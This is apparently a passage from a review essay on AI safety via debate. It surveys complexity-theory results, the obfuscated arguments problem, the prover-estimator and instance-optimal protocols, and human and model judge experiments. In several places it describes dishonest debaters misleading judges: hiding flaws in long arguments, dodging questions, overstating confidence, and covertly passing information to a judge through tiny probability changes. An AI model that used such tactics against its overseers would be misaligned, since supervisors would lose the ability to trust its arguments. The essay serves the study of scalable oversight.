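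The main attraction of the result is that, for a fixed *K*, the number of human answers stays the same however long the computation gets. But with the constants printed in the paper and *K* = 1, the judge would need about 20 million human answers to settle a single objection. Far fewer might be enough in practice, since the proof only sets out to show that the number does not grow.

The protocol also requires the debaters to predict very accurately what people would say, which the paper acknowledges may overestimate AI systems. The theory defines the "correct" answer as the one that follows from people's typical judgements, so the protocol won't correct a mistake that most people share. Any safety argument based on debate has to deal with that problem separately.

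Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, found a different gap. A proposer can change its stated probabilities by amounts too small for the critic to win by objecting, and use these changes to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict will usually still be correct, but the theorem does not limit what else the debate conveys.

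### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, from the question and the transcript together, for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length.

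Cross-examination gives a simple upper limit on the number of bits the judge must read. Any such function can be computed by a circuit, a network of logic gates with two inputs each. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the number of one gate it considers wrong. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify that gate, then three more for its output and two inputs. For a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

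No protocol can do much better on a function that depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can read at most 1,023 different positions across all possible debates. If the function depends on *n* bits, the judge must be able to read each of them in some possible debate, so the judge must be allowed to read at least log₂ *n* bits per debate. Letting the judge choose at random where to look lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

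The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) },

where DQC is debate query complexity and O(log *n*) means at most some fixed multiple of log *n*. The "/poly" gives the judge a crib sheet of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. To prove that every function in PSPACE/poly needs so little reading, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate and then have the proposer carry out the judge's own reasoning, gate by gate, so that the judge only has to check one gate of it. For the converse, they note that a judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many places. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge would never look at, and a lookup table on the crib sheet can do the judging. So whenever debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle a question, it also lets the judge settle it by reading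 a tiny part of the transcript.

The paper illustrates this with a question a million bits long, which it says needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. Twenty is really the minimum, and the circuit protocol would take 43 bits for a problem that needs *n*² gates and 63 for one that needs *n*³. These numbers are still tiny, but they don't measure how long the judging takes. Checking a logic gate takes a moment, while deciding whether a study has a clear flaw might take an expert a day. The model also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves out the human oracle. The paper lists both as open problems, along with whether debates between real language models behave this way at all.

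### What experimenters can take from the theorems

The PSPACE result gives experimenters very little to test, much less than some of the other theorems do. Whenever judges do badly, a defender can reply that the debaters did not play perfectly or that the judge made mistakes, and this will be true of every experiment. The theorem mostly restates the hope behind debate under assumptions that make it come true. It was more useful for designing the game, because it showed how much a judge gains when one side commits to a claim about the whole and the other chooses which part to examine.

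Doubly-efficient debate leads to sharper predictions, although the paper does not present them as predictions. A judge who sees only the disputed step should be about as accurate as one who reads the entire argument. This should hold as arguments grow from ten steps to a thousand, but not when small errors build up from step to step or when the debaters are bad at predicting what people will say. Researchers could test these predictions on long solutions with known errors, without waiting for superhuman systems.

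The theorem is also a good example of a change that follows from the programme's plan. Irving and colleagues had named unlimited debaters and random steps as gaps in their theory, and the 2023 protocols address both by forcing debaters to make more detailed commitments. To do this, the protocols had to be restricted to arguments that a person could check in full, but the restriction at least lets us say in advance which untried questions debate should handle.

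These proofs establish that an honest debater has a winning strategy and, in the doubly-efficient case, that playing it is computationally feasible, but they don't show that training will work. Two models that learn from a real judge's verdicts might find that strategy, or they might find a weakness in the judge that the theorem's oracle does not have.

Debate query complexity also gives a clear prediction that doubling the size of the computation adds about one bit to what the judge reads. But bits are a poor measure of the expert time that supervision takes. Part of the paper also moves towards complexity theory. A proof that a problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 bits would imply that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates, while the best lower bound the paper cites is about 5*n*. Complexity theorists would be delighted by such a proof, but this is the kind of drift that Lakatos criticised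 in Carnap's work.

The most useful theorem for choosing which questions to experiment on may be a limit proved by Li and colleagues. If human judgement is treated as a black box, no protocol can avoid needing more checking when an argument is more fragile. For example, a claim might be true if most of 99 published papers support it. If a proposer falsely says that two-thirds of them do, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must be wrong or misdescribed, so checking a few at random will probably expose the lie. If it says that 50 of the 99 do, one bad paper would overturn the claim, and the critic may have to check all 50. To do better on fragile arguments, researchers would have to assume something more specific about how people judge, and only experiments can show whether such an assumption is true.

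## The obfuscated arguments problem and the protocols that answer it

Fragile arguments caused problems in practice before anyone proved theorems about them. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI staged debates between people. Knowledgeable debaters stood in for capable AI systems, and the judges knew less than the debaters. The researchers wanted to find rules under which honest debaters reliably won, or else to explain clearly why no rules would work, and by the end of 2020 they were closer to the explanation.

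### Debates about physics puzzles

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube was displacing its own weight of water.) One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, a more demanding test than most later studies have set. They had first planned to compare debate statistically with simpler methods, but decided that the effect should be obvious if honesty had the advantage the theory predicts.

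Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on each one. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team changed the rules after each kind of failure. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists the results.

| What went wrong | Rule added |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater evaded questions | Each side states definite claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
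| True claims added up to a misleading impression | Debaters may argue about which answer the claims support |
| A phrase had two meanings, and the debater switched between them | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| A debater kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs part of the debater's score |
| A debater overstated its certainty | Scores depend on the accuracy of stated probabilities |
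| Two uncertain claims could not both be true | Each answer takes the same side's earlier answers as given |

The rule about certainty addresses exaggerated confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will prefer the dishonest debater 98 times in 100. The new scoring penalised the dishonest debater so heavily in the other two cases that exaggerating no longer helped.

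Most of these changes follow the original plan of forcing commitments and narrowing disputes. The penalty for choosing a topic is more of a patch for an earlier rule, which let debaters choose the topic and so made it possible for them to argue in circles. In August 2020 Barnes invited outsiders to try to break the latest rules, and suggested that there might later be prizes for winning dishonestly.

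### A flaw that nobody can find

One problem remained after all the changes. In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. The honest side knew that, without friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

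Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, but neither can find it. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A liar can still claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that the two claims look equally plausible. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could use that ability to factor the number. Some widely used encryption depends on factoring such numbers being too hard.

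The same trick works without prime numbers. Suppose the liar wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is 50% likely to be true, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Exactly one is false, but a debater can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false.) The liar can then support each claim in the same way, using new 50–50 statements. That gives four claims, then eight, and after ten rounds 1,024, with exactly one false each time.

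In a recursive debate, the honest side has to choose which half to dispute in each round. In the halving game for a computer program, it can choose by comparing the liar's account with its own record of the computation. With an obfuscated argument, it has no such record and must guess. It guesses right in all ten rounds only once in 1,024 debates on average, and the liar wins the rest.

The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because a correct argument may also need 1,024 steps. All of its steps will pass inspection, but so will 1,023 steps of the false argument. The judge would have to check 512 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. The opponent of either argument can make the same complaint, that it contains a mistake they cannot locate.

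Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments like this for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments could look similar. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win. This is good evidence that the problem occurs outside mathematics, but it doesn't show how common it is. The questions all came from one subject, and Barnes said the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

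Readers suggested two solutions. One was to let the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Barnes replied that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and so be hard to justify to a lay judge. The other was to make both sides write out their full arguments in advance. This works if the arguments are short enough to write out. Doubly-efficient debate later used the same approach.

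Under the restriction, debate loses most of the power that the 2018 theorem established. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, people could trust only conclusions in a class called MA. A judge with random numbers can check these conclusions from one written proof, so MA is believed to be much closer to NP than PSPACE is.

They allowed one other exception, for arguments so robust that a false conclusion would require many flaws. If a liar needed 256 false steps out of 1,024, checking one step at random would find a false one a quarter of the time. The later protocols build on this exception.

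The obfuscated arguments problem also affects iterated amplification, a rival to debate that Barnes described on the podcast AXRP (2021). In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can pass small parts of a question to earlier versions of the model. Those parts may include questions that the model cannot answer, and the mistakes can be as hard to find as they are in debate. Obfuscation was therefore a reason to doubt the whole idea of supervising AI by splitting up questions, and it gave no reason to prefer amplification to debate.

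### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version of a protocol that three of its authors proposed in June 2025. The debater who makes the argument is the prover. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The prover gains, in effect, by betting successfully against those odds.

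1. The prover answers the question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The protocol makes a random draw with that probability and pays the prover a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
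3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each subclaim, and works out whether the current claim would follow. The result is 1 if it follows and 0 if not. A prover that said "too low" gets this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. A prover that said "too high" gets the reverse, and "about right" earns nothing.
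5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 75%, and specifies that exactly one subclaim is false. Every random draw from these probabilities then includes one false subclaim, so the main claim never follows. This matches the estimator's 0, and the prover earns nothing in step 4.

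The prover now picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low. The judge will find the subclaim true three times out of four, and the prover will gain 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The fourth time, it will lose 0.75. Its average gain is

¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. The estimator breaks even without finding the flaw because its probabilities accurately reflect its ignorance. If the prover hides the flaw further by splitting each claim into four for five rounds, the estimator can give each of the 1,024 final claims a probability of 1,023/1,024.

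The estimates have to be consistent with each other. If the estimator treated the four subclaims as independent, all four would come out true in about 32% of the draws, and a prover who expected this could exploit the conflict with the original 0.

The prover would also profit if it knew where the flaw was, for instance because it had planted a bug in some code. It could keep choosing subclaims it knew to be true and collect 0.25 each time. The theorem prevents this by letting the estimator consult the prover's strategy. In the discussion of the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said that the two sides must therefore be similar, as when one model plays both roles. A much stronger prover could still hide flaws.

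Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that good estimates exist in general by starting with an estimator that treats all combinations of true and false as equally likely. Whenever the prover can tell the estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to remove the difference. They show that this must end after a limited number of corrections, so the final estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. That computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover must split claims into only a few parts at a time.

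Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find it. The right estimates also depend on what the prover does, so the paper recommends training the estimator several times for each change to the prover.

### What stability requires

For an honest prover to be able to win too, the theorem needs an assumption called stability. Suppose a claim follows from its subclaims, and someone gives each subclaim's correct answer at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims can create only small doubts about the claim.

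In the earlier example, a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If 66 do, an opponent has to cast roughly 25% doubt on each of them to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, 2% doubt on each is enough, so ρ is 50. If the claim instead requires all 99 papers to be right, ρ is 99.

Whoever runs the debate chooses a limit for ρ in advance, and the stakes rise by that factor each round. With a limit of 4 and a single split, the opening reward is 1/16 and the final stake is 1. An honest prover with a correct answer earns that opening reward if the estimator is also honest.

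Now suppose the correct answer depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true, and the estimator lies. It gives the main claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false, which makes each of them 99% likely. The prover can only pick one subclaim, say that 99% is too low, and gain 0.01. A dishonest prover with one hidden flaw among 100 subclaims would also gain 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100, and would lose 0.99 in the other. As in the original problem, the protocol cannot efficiently tell the two provers apart, so it gives neither the full reward.

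Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. An unstable argument may make an honest prover lose the debate, but it doesn't help a liar win. This is an advantage over the 2020 rules, which let the liar win. But rejecting an answer makes people safer only if developers then do without it, rather than getting it from a less careful method because they need it.

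Much could be lost if important questions are unstable. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, one bug can make a program insecure, and one overlooked consequence can make a plan dangerous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical claims and using debate for the rest. For code, they suggest that the prover supply many tests, so that its case still holds if any one of them is doubted. These suggestions don't cover arguments that are both fragile and informal, which seem to include many of the 2020 physics arguments. Barnes said in the discussion of the 2025 post that the protocol did not solve the original examples.

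The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it might face. A system doesn't meet this condition if it knows a correct answer from patterns in its training data but cannot justify it in steps that people understand.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

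### The instance-optimal protocol

Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. These answers must yield the original claim under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote. The critic calculates ρ for this argument. If ρ is above the agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking those on which more depends, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim. At the end, the judge checks one claim.

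If the original claim is false, the prover must give enough wrong answers to change the conclusion. The critic's weighted choice picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so it reaches a wrong final claim with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ* after *d* rounds. An honest prover always wins, so a single loss in repeated debates shows that the claim is false.

Suppose there are three rounds, each with 99 subclaims. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 human judgements. Each debate takes one.

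| Support the prover claims in each round | ρ | Smallest chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | about 4 | 1 in 64 | about 290 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | more than checking everything |

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in three ways. Its guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, so the critic doesn't have to adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Finally, a prover gains nothing from knowing where the flaw in its argument is, because it no longer chooses which subclaim to examine.

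The limit they proved for black-box judgement means that no protocol can do much better, provided that the final claims are all different. To be right 99% of the time on the 66-paper example, any protocol needs at least 63 human judgements, and this protocol needs about 290. They use "instance-optimal" to mean that the limit applies to each particular argument, not just the hardest ones.

The protocol still rests on strong assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim, people must be able to confirm that the subclaims settle the question, and the judge must be right about the last subclaim. The critic now has to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know whether any of the prover's answers are true, so an ordinary computer program could often do its job. That fits awkwardly with the hard core of debate, in which competition between two systems of similar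 ability makes lies hard to defend. The protocol relies mainly on stability and resembles a well-designed audit. Li and colleagues leave open whether other rules could make better use of a critic as capable as the prover.

### What the repair predicts

This episode is the programme's clearest example of an anomaly followed by a repair. The anomaly was partly foreseen, because the 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and Irving had raised the general worry before the experiments. OpenAI's debates showed that people could deliberately create the problem in ordinary language. Doubly-efficient debate then avoided it by covering only arguments that a debater could write out in full. The stability protocols also cover some longer arguments and specify which ones.

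That specification leads to three testable predictions that earlier versions of debate did not make. If two arguments are equally long and their steps are equally hard, judges should do much better on the one with the lower ρ. The number of human checks should grow with ρ*ᵈ*, not with the size of the argument. A prover that hides a flaw should earn nothing, on average, against a well-trained estimator.

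Barnes and Christiano had already said in 2020 that robust arguments should escape the problem, so the new theory deserves little credit for the general distinction between robust and fragile arguments. It does add precise figures for the number of checks required, and the claim that better rules alone cannot reduce that number much. If real debaters reliably settled fragile arguments with far fewer checks, the black-box model of human judgement would be incomplete.

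None of the predictions has been confirmed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on prover-estimator debate but did not test obfuscation. In Lakatos's terms, the repair is theoretically but not yet empirically progressive.

No one has shown that real tasks are usually stable, either. Brown-Cohen and Irving said in 2025 that their work did not settle this, and the 2026 revision still calls for research into when debates in messy, informal settings can be stable. The revision predicts that ρ will be small in empirical science and law, but supports this with an invented example about drug studies. Brown-Cohen and Irving also argued that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible. But the judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, which is difficult if, say, several studies used the same data.

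Barnes thinks the honest debaters of 2020 may just have used poor tactics and missed stronger arguments based on independent lines of evidence. Researchers could test this by repeating the physics debates with debaters who have practised looking for such arguments. Jacob Pfau, who has co-written with Irving about debate, proposed another test, in which debaters see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. The judge cannot see the proof, so the debaters must rely on their sense of what a natural proof would look like, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. Irving agreed in the same discussion that new datasets were needed, because the experiments on scalable oversight since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments.

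## Experiments with human judges

Most later studies with people have tested a simpler question than the 2020 debates did, namely whether someone who reads a debate chooses the right answer more often than someone who gets other help, or none. The results depend heavily on what the comparison group gets.

### Two null results on reading questions

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those defending a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

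The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some saw the story and the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Judges did best with the story and quotations, and adding the arguments didn't help. The writers had not responded to each other's arguments, and the researchers suspected that debate needs such rebuttals.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reading arguments and counter-arguments helps judges choose the right answer. Ten professional writers wrote the counter-arguments, and the 16 best of 32 candidate judges had up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time without either. When the payment scheme encouraged judges to abstain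 unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither arguments nor counter-arguments had a statistically significant effect. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this, since two reviewers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Longer debates about a hidden text

The next study from New York University changed almost everything except the source of the questions.

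| | April 2022 | October 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Length | One argument each | One argument and one reply each | Until the judge stopped, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters |
| Comparison | Story and quotations, no arguments | Story and quotations, no arguments | One adviser, assigned the right answer half the time |
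| Result | No gain | No gain | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues had 19 people serve as both debaters and judges, 12 of them from the university's debate team. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods worked equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time (p = 0.04).

The debates were also shorter, and the judges did better despite seeing less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies). Their mistakes suggest that debate helped because an opponent can quote evidence that a dishonest consultant withholds. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This supports the theory better than the ten-point gap does, because it shows how having an opponent helps.

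The studies also made different comparisons, since Parrish's team compared arguments with quotations alone and Michael's team had no such condition. Michael's judges might have done just as well if they had seen only the quotations chosen by both sides. The 2022 and 2023 results are therefore compatible. Opposed experts may help mainly by selecting evidence, while their arguments about it add little.

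The statistics are also fairly fragile. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed the consultancy condition in June, and the mix of participants changed during the study. Their main test treats the sessions as independent, although the same 19 people took part in many of them. The researchers ran extra checks for these problems.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 fooled judges in only 13% of its dishonest consultancies, while human consultants fooled them in 40% of theirs. Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilful debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. That would be an important result, because supervisors need a method that improves as AI systems do. But the inference is based on only two kinds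 of debater, and judges' accuracy with GPT-4 did not differ significantly from their accuracy with humans in either debate or consultancy.

The mistakes in the human debates give some support to the same idea. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest side had overlooked important evidence that a better debater would have used, though the researchers acknowledged that a better liar would also make fewer errors. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. A mistake could have more than one cause.

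### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people have an opinion about a story they haven't read, so in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate also works on people who already have views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

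| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate finished ten points ahead of consultancy overall (p < 0.01). Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its lead was larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, not significant, p = 0.2). The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, while debate improved both groups by about seven points. The difference in consultancy's effect might be due to chance (p = 0.13). The sceptics also began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so the study shows that debate helps people with different views, but provides less evidence on whether it can overcome a strong false belief.

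The consultancy results depend heavily on the coin toss that decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer. Across the published results combined, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges kept responding this way, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would match debate. Real AI systems are often more reliable than that, and people who know this will probably trust them more.

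Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They told people that an AI model was usually but not always correct, and let them see its answers. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model answered three of the four correctly. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both options, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

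Judges who read the arguments finished with 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for those who did not, but there was no statistically significant overall benefit. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's answers, which were 75% correct. The arguments did help when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

A judge who always agrees with the model is hard to beat on accuracy but useless for training, because such a judge rewards the model's mistakes as much as its correct answers. For training, catching the model's errors therefore matters more than beating its overall accuracy, and the arguments seem to have helped judges in the cases where the model was wrong.

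In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the AI model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This shows that giving judges more time and outside sources doesn't necessarily make them more critical, although the study didn't involve a debate.

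The same researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot did worse. Some of the original gain probably came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy will stop working once models know nearly everything their supervisors do.

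### The largest study

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded the idea was not viable.

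Each participant first said whether they accepted a general claim about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers used these answers to balance true and false general beliefs within the groups, and randomly dropped some responses where one kind was too common. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Debates had three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and each person judged only one.

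| Procedure | People | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, later discussed with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

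The last two rows give the scores before any discussion. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, because a study that runs many tests will find some "significant" results by chance. (The paper puts the total at 507 people, but the five groups in its results add up to 493.)

The debate group started well below 50% accuracy, so some of its improvement could come from having more wrong answers to correct. The individual changes suggest that this doesn't explain all of it. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong (35%) switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right (11%) switched away from it. Consultancy changed people's minds more often than debate did, but at similar rates among those who had been wrong (41%) and those who had been right (44%). It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving their accuracy.

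Carro and colleagues tested debate and consultancy separately for human judges and did not report a direct comparison. A rough calculation from their figures gives p ≈ 0.25 for the difference in final accuracy and p ≈ 0.03 for the difference in improvement, before any adjustment. Debate judges also earned more, an average of £16.93 an hour against £11.48 for consultancy judges, so they may have tried harder.

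The headline gain of 16 points is probably too high. The people in the last two rows also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, and they improved by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the true statement and 25 switching away from it. This 10-point gain has stronger evidence behind it than the 16-point gain because it comes from more than three times as many people.

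People who started with a false general belief gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than chance. There were only 45 people in this group, and the change was not significant after adjustment.

### Related questions and group votes

To test whether the benefit carries over, Carro's team had 89 people read a debate on one subject and then answer a question about a related one. For example, someone who read about the supersonic flight ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), which was not significantly better than guessing.

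The researchers argue that debate's benefit transfers, because this score is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who were asked about the subject they had read about. But the interval for the difference between the two scores runs from −15 to +13 points, so it is compatible with no transfer. The design also made transfer easier, because each debater had to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement. A reader persuaded that supersonic airliners had existed could therefore work out the answer to the second question.

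Accuracy was highest when judgments were combined by vote. The researchers afterwards formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (adjusted p = 0.028 for both increases). Confidence was informative, since judgments with a confidence of at least 85 were correct 75% of the time.

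These groups are made up of answers from the other experiments, so they do not independently confirm that debate works. The researchers could also have grouped the same people differently, and it would help to know how much the result varies across groupings. Actual discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards, but it did raise their confidence. If supervisors want to use several judges, these results suggest collecting their votes separately, which is also cheaper.

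### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Before | After debate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
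| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The paper's title contrasts these models with people, but most of the models, unlike the people, could already answer most of the questions correctly without debate. Debate could therefore correct few of their answers but could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Even after losing accuracy, all but one of the models still scored higher than the people in the main debate group, whose accuracy was 57.6%.

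To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their average starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, both significant gains similar to the human one, but it barely changed accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. These results are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps to a false belief may only be following its instructions.

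The smallest models had the more basic problem of tending to choose whichever argument came first. When Gemma was not instructed to hold any belief, it was right 67.7% of the time if the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% if it came second. A debater trained against such a judge would gain more from speaking first than from being right.

Discussion led model judges to conform to one another. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven that mixed models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Theorists have proposed juries to protect against debaters who exploit a judge's weaknesses, but these results suggest that copies of one model would make a poor jury.

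### Known answers, untrained debaters and lay judges

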